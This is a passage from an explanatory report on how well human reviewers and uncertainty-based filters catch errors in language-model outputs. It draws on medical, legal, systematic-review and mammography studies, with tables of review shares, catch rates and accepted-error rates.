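| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three groups, but people given the explanation accepted nearly every answer, so they were usually right about the correct answers and missed most of the wrong ones. They were also just as confident as the other groups.

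The explanations were more one-sided than necessary because the researchers had told the model to justify the answer. But *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that explanations also fell short in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, where biased AI advice made doctors' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the effect. Passages have a drawback too. When an answer combined information from several parts of an article, people with the full article were the most accurate, although their lead over the passages group could have been due to chance.

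At these speeds, checking a 29-sentence clinical note with one claim per sentence would take about 22 minutes with the full source, 16 with passages and 12 with explanations. Clinicians would work at different speeds, but even checking with passages would take longer than the 11 minutes per document in the *CARE* study. Clinicians in the simulations covered by *For the record* spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing a draft note.

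Legal reviewers have also benefited from seeing the source. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that flags defects in debt cases and quotes the evidence. Software discards any quotation it can't find in the case file, so the assistant can't show an invented one. In a test with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. On the requirements that took the most searching, errors fell by up to 53%. Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from speed, because the study counted any requirement a student hadn't reached within ten minutes as satisfied.

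Checking a summary against its source passages doesn't help reviewers much with omissions, and the same is true of other checks that start from the summary. In *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) describe a prototype they built that lists facts from a witness's testimony that the summary leaves out. They haven't tested it on users.

### Highlighting doubtful words

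Results for highlighting are mixed. In a test at the consulting firm Accenture, 140 research staff used ChatGPT output to write two executive summaries. This output carried different amounts of highlighting to mark correct statements, possible errors and omissions (Fortune, 2024). According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, highlighting could raise accuracy without significantly increasing the time people needed.

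*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a larger randomized experiment, in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images. Highlighting uncertain words and showing a permanent disclaimer each made people less likely to accept wrong advice in at least some versions of the test. But neither generally made people better at telling good advice from bad, so they presumably rejected more good advice too.

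Highlighting can help only if it marks the right words, and the GSK study described earlier gave little reason to think that a model's entropy identifies them.

### Second readers and planted errors

Second readers and routine planted errors are obvious remedies, and their costs are easy to estimate, but no published study appears to have tested either on language model output.

In the first example, a second reader for all 1,140 flagged outputs would take another 209 hours. If each reader independently catches 80% of errors, about 6 errors would remain in the flagged outputs instead of 32. If their misses have a correlation of 0.42, the figure measured between frontier models, about 17 would remain. The second reader would catch 15 to 26 more errors, while spending the same 209 hours on randomly chosen accepted outputs would catch only about four. The second reader shouldn't see the first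 one's verdict, or deference to a colleague may replace automation bias.

An organization can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many they catch. It then removes any they missed before anyone uses the output. Reviewing 50 planted errors would take about nine hours. If reviewers caught 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would be 66% to 90%. In the first example, a catch rate in that range would leave between 56 and 94 errors. The planted errors should include omissions and false claims with convincing citations, because a test made up of obvious mistakes would overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

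## How much checking the filters save and what they miss

Reviewing 30% of outputs at random catches about 30% of the errors, so a filter is worth having only if the share of errors it catches is well above the share of outputs it sends to review. The filter in the first example catches 80% of errors and sends 11.4% of outputs to review. Most published filters have sent more outputs to review and caught fewer of the errors.

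The best evidence comes from medicine. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) filtered the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to questions about scans. Two studies used confidence to decide which patient records needed a manual check. *Confidence-linked and uncertainty-based staged framework for phenotype validation using large language models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covered stroke cases, and *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered orthopaedic notes.

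Two other studies dealt with medical research papers. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) trained a model to read the results of randomized trials. In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) had three models choose papers for systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a question.

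The table also includes two mammography studies, RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Their AI isn't a language model, but both studies counted missed cancers. Most of the catch rates below are calculated from published counts and accuracies.

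| | Wrong without a filter | Review share | Catch rate | Accepted-error rate | Serious errors counted separately |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Radiology questions, GPT-4o | 48.3% | 52.7% | 77% | 23.7% | No |
| Radiology questions, GPT-4.1 | 45.2% | 29.3% | 50% | 31.7% | No |
| Stroke cases | about 12% | 26.6% | unclear | about 6–10% | No |
| Orthopaedic notes | 28.5% | 27.7% | 60% | 15.6% | No |
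| Trial results | 7.3% | 20.0% | 72% | 2.6% | No |
| Systematic-review screening, six datasets | 5–28% | 15–43% | about 50–85% | 1–19% | Missed papers only |
| Mammography, simulation | – | 61.9% | – | 0.14% (missed cancers only) | Yes |
| Mammography, Swedish trial | – | 100% | – | No accepted outputs | Yes |

The accepted-error rates differ mainly because some models made far more errors before filtering. The accepted-error rate was six times as high with the orthopaedic filter as with the filter for trial results, but their catch rates were fairly close. If the orthopaedic model had been wrong only 7.3% of the time, the same filter would have left an error rate of about 3.5%.

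### Radiology questions

Wienholt and colleagues used 706 questions. Of these, 500 came from a public test, split equally among questions about the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ and the abnormality. The other 206 asked for a diagnosis from a hospital image. Each model answered every question 15 times, and the filter rejected questions whose answers had a semantic entropy above a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.6, as in the antibiotic example.

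At 0.3, the filter kept GPT-4o's answers to 334 questions, and accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%. It let through 79 of the model's 341 wrong answers and rejected 110 right ones. For GPT-4.1, it kept answers to 499 questions, including 158 of the model's 319 wrong answers. The figure of 158 is based on an accuracy of 68.3% on the kept questions, which follows from the paper's separate results for the two collections and matches its reported gain of 13.5 percentage points. The paper also gives this accuracy as 63.8%, which would mean 181 wrong answers.

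GPT-4.1's answers varied less, so the same cut-off rejected fewer of them, which makes the filter seem much worse on that model. At the looser cut-off of 0.6, the filter also kept 499 questions for GPT-4o. The results for the two collections imply that about half of GPT-4o's errors then got through, as with GPT-4.1. Wienholt and colleagues therefore advise choosing a cut-off for each model.

The next table shows which questions the filter accepted at 0.3.

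| Question | Asked | GPT-4o: accepted | GPT-4o: wrong | GPT-4.1: accepted | GPT-4.1: wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Type of scan | 125 | 114 | 18 | 115 | 17 |
| Imaging plane | 125 | 105 | 22 | 117 | 26 |
| Organ | 125 | 75 | 17 | 110 | 18 |
| Abnormality | 125 | 11 | 7 | 31 | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 206 | 29 | 15 | 126 | 69 |

The filter was least useful for abnormalities, which are usually the reason for doing a scan. GPT-4.1 got 16 of the 125 abnormality questions right. Of the 31 that passed the filter, it got 3 right, so its accuracy fell from 12.8% to 9.7%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 13.6% to 36.4%, but only 11 questions passed the filter. Abnormality and diagnosis questions accounted for 97 of GPT-4.1's 158 errors that passed the filter.

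Much of the overall gain came from rejecting the harder kinds of question. A hospital that used no filter, but accepted every answer about scan type, plane or organ and rejected the rest, would accept 375 answers, of which 74.1% would be right with GPT-4o and 80.0% with GPT-4.1. For GPT-4o that is nearly as good as semantic entropy, and it doesn't require 15 answers per question. Within these three kinds of question, the filter raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 74.1% to 80.6%, much less than the overall gain. Tests of a filter should therefore check whether it can separate right from wrong answers to the same kind of question.

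The filter cost about $0.72 per question with GPT-4o, mostly for comparing the 15 answers with one another, which took up to 210 checks. The checks can run in parallel, so the whole process would take about six seconds.

### Stroke cases and orthopaedic notes

Lee and colleagues used imaging reports to classify stroke-related hospital stays at 24 Korean hospitals. Their system, CLUES, has three stages. A language model first classifies each case without examples, and software calculates the entropy of its confidence values to find the uncertain cases. The model then classifies those cases again, with some of the confident ones as examples. People review the cases that are still uncertain.

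Of 1,072 test cases, the first stage accepted 507 and the second 280, which left 285 for manual review. The accepted cases had F1 scores of 0.94 in the first stage and 0.82 in the second. If we treat F1 as a rough substitute for accuracy, about 30 of the first 507 and 50 of the next 280 were wrong. The second stage therefore halved manual reviews but probably more than doubled accepted errors.

The final F1 of 0.955 includes the manual reviews. Physicians had also supplied the reference labels, and the study's abstract doesn't state whether the manual stage used new readings or reused those labels. If it reused them, the 285 manual decisions were correct by definition, and 0.955 is the best score that real reviewers could achieve. The roughly 48 remaining errors would then all be among the 787 accepted cases, an error rate of 6%, though the scores for the two automatic stages suggest about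 10%.

Ali and colleagues tested a classifier, a smaller kind of language model that doesn't write text. It assigns notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi to one of six categories, such as spine or hip problems. The system accepts a category only if the classifier's confidence is at least 60%, the symptoms fit a list that physicians have reviewed, and the note passes a check for problems such as mixed scripts.

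Combining confidence with the extra checks sent 1,385 of 5,000 notes to review and caught 861 of the 1,425 errors, or about 60%. Confidence alone would have sent 1,250 notes and caught about 48%. The extra checks seem to help, but the researchers set up each version separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one check.

The results are also inconsistent. Ali and colleagues describe the 5,000 notes as a random sample of their test data, but the classifier got 71.5% of the sample right and averaged 87.9% on the full test data. Accuracy on a random sample that large should be within about one percentage point of the full average. They call the sample a stress test, but that doesn't explain the gap, so the filter needs another test before anyone relies on these figures.

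Even if accurate, the 60% is only the share of errors sent for review, and the study involved no real reviewers. For illustration, Ali and colleagues assume that reviewers would correct 70% of those errors. About 822 errors would then remain, or 16.4% of all notes.

### Three models that must agree

Systematic reviewers often screen thousands of titles and abstracts to find a few dozen relevant papers. Hilkenmeier and colleagues had three language models label each paper as relevant or irrelevant. They accepted the label only if all three models agreed, and had people decide the rest.

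Across the six datasets, the models agreed on about 81% of papers, and 81% to 99% of their unanimous labels were right. The catch rates in the table come from comparing these results with a majority vote by the same models. On one dataset of 471 papers, the rule caught roughly 83% of the majority vote's errors while sending 15% of papers to review, which is close to the results of the filter in the first example.

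The serious error here is rejecting a relevant paper, because nobody will look at it again. Among the accepted labels, the models missed between 0% and 15% of the relevant papers, depending on the dataset. On the measles dataset they missed 12%, or around 60 papers, even though the three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Phi 4) came from different developers.

The workflow also requires people to screen more than the 19% of papers on which the models disagree. They first screen 10% to 20% of the papers to test whether the models are good enough for that particular review, and go back to manual screening if they aren't. If the models pass, people would screen about 27% to 35% of the papers in total. This is still a large saving, because guidelines call for two people to screen every paper. If two people screen each test paper and one settles each disagreement, the number of human readings falls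 from 2 per paper to between 0.37 and 0.55.

Overall accuracy is not very informative when relevant papers are rare. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues, 2026) tested single models on five reviews. In one review, only 18 of 3,937 papers were relevant, so a program that rejected every paper would be 99.5% accurate.

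In that study, the model that saved the most work also missed the most relevant papers. Qwen 2.5 cut the number of papers for people to read by 76% to 99% but found only 77% to 89% of the relevant ones. In a review of statins, it missed 7 of 30. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash cut the number to read by 62% to 97% and found at least 90% of the relevant papers.

### Mammography, where missed cancers come to light

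Cancer screening, unlike most language-model tests, lets researchers count some of the errors that nobody noticed at the time. If AI misses a tumour, doctors may find it later as an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed between screening rounds.

RSNA describes a simulation by Sarah Verboom and colleagues that used 41,469 past mammograms from the Netherlands, where two radiologists normally read each one. The AI gave a probability of cancer and an estimate of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty was low, the AI's decision stood, and otherwise two radiologists read the mammogram. The researchers set the cut-offs on half the data and tested them on the other half.

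The AI was certain about 38% of mammograms, which it would have read alone. The combined system would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and would have recalled almost the same share of women for further tests. On the mammograms it read alone, the AI detected 85.4% of cancers, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. About 9.8 in 1,000 of these women had cancer, so the AI would have missed about 1.4 cancers per 1,000 of these mammograms and the radiologists about 1.1. For example, the AI would have missed an early cancer in a 52-year-old woman, which the first radiologist had also scored as normal.

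The Swedish trial is stronger evidence because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening and followed them afterwards. The AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

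AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the trial also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, a review share of 100%. The trial shows that AI can safely replace many second readings, but it didn't test what happens when no radiologist reads a mammogram.

Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports on a study of live screening in which radiologists didn't read the roughly two thirds of mammograms that AI rated low-risk. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much.

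### Saved reviews and saved hours

Extra recalls can use up the time that AI saves. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that an increase in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would raise the work of assessing recalled women from 6.2 to 10.8 person-years. This added work is more than the time radiologists would save if AI replaced one of the two readers. The rise in the live study was proportionally much smaller, so it would add less work.

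None of the language-model results in the first table measures reviewers' hours. Flagged outputs are probably harder than average, so they may take longer to check. If each flagged orthopaedic note took twice as long to check as an accepted one, reviewing the flagged 27.7% would take 43% of the time needed to review all the notes. That would save 57% of reviewers' time, compared with the 72% implied by the share of notes flagged.

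### Why savings shrink as the limit tightens

Li's results show that the share of answers that need review grows as fewer errors are allowed through. The model answered 1,218 questions about whether a treatment in a trial had significantly raised or lowered an outcome, and Li then ranked the answers by confidence.

| Answers accepted | Errors among them | Accepted-error rate | Review share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
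| 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% | 0% |
| 975 | 25 | 2.6% | 20% |
| 427 | 0 | 0% observed | 65% |

The 243 least confident answers contained 64 errors, so a reviewer would find one in about every four answers. The next 548 contained only 25, or one in 22, so removing these last errors took more than twice as many reviews as removing the first 64. Similarly, tightening the error limit on OCBC's real invoices from 20% to 5% cut the share of fields accepted from 66.5% to 28.1%.

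A stricter cut-off eventually stops helping, because confidently wrong answers pass even the strictest one. If 5% of the answers that pass the strictest cut-off are wrong, no cut-off can reliably bring the error rate down to 1%. The organization then needs a different check or has to review every answer, and the filter saves no work. In the medical-image tests described earlier, no cut-off could guarantee an error rate of even 5% or less for any model.

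A filter also misses errors when there are more wrong answers than reviewers can check. With the same 20% review share as Li's model, Wang's probe on financial questions caught only 38% to 45% of errors. This was partly because over 30% of the answers were wrong, so even a perfect ranking would have left some errors unreviewed.

### What better models change

The models in these studies were much weaker than those of late 2026. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, which lowers the accepted-error rate even if the filter gets no better. The next table shows this for a hypothetical filter that catches 60% of errors and flags 15% of right answers, rates close to those of the orthopaedic filter.

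| Wrong without a filter | Review share | Accepted-error rate | Reviews per error caught |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 28.5% | 27.8% | 15.8% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 17.3% | 2.4% | 5.8 |
| 1% | 15.5% | 0.5% | 26 |

The share of answers sent to review never falls below 15%, because the filter flags 15% of right answers. To save more work, the organization has to loosen the cut-off, which a better model may allow. If the error limit is 2% and the model is wrong 1% of the time, the organization could meet the limit without a filter, although it might still want one to catch serious errors.

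But the catch rate may not stay at 60%. As earlier sections described, more capable models often repeat their remaining mistakes more consistently, so a filter that compares answers will miss a larger share of them. If the catch rate in the last row fell to 30%, the accepted-error rate would rise from 0.5% to 0.8%. That is still far lower than the weaker models' rates, so a better model will usually be worth using even if it makes the filter less useful.

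The more accurate a model is, the more accurate its reviewers need to be. Li sent a small model's 243 least confident answers to Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without special training for the task. Total accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.7%, because the small model had been right on 74% of those answers and Gemma was right on only 69%. Human reviewers could also lower accuracy if they check a strong model's answers too quickly or without the evidence.

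Mammography also shows why cut-offs need retesting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32%. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, the new cases differed from the old ones and the cut-off had to change.

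### When a test finds no errors

The 427 most confident answers in Li's test contained no errors, but with 95% confidence the true error rate could still be as high as 0.7%. It could be even higher in practice, because the 1,218 questions came from only 333 articles, so the answers weren't fully independent, and because the error-free group was identified only after the errors were known.

If one accepted output in 1,000 contained an error that could badly hurt a patient, a test of 427 accepted outputs would have a 65% chance of finding none. At that rate, a hospital that accepted 10,000 outputs should expect about ten of these errors.

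A serious error also has to be recognized before anyone can count it. A wrong dose in a discharge summary may cause harm weeks later at another hospital, where nobody connects it to the summary.

Measuring rare harm can take a lot of evidence. The Swedish trial found only about 175 interval cancers among the 105,915 women analysed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial met its target, but it couldn't show that AI reduced interval cancers or rule out a modest increase.
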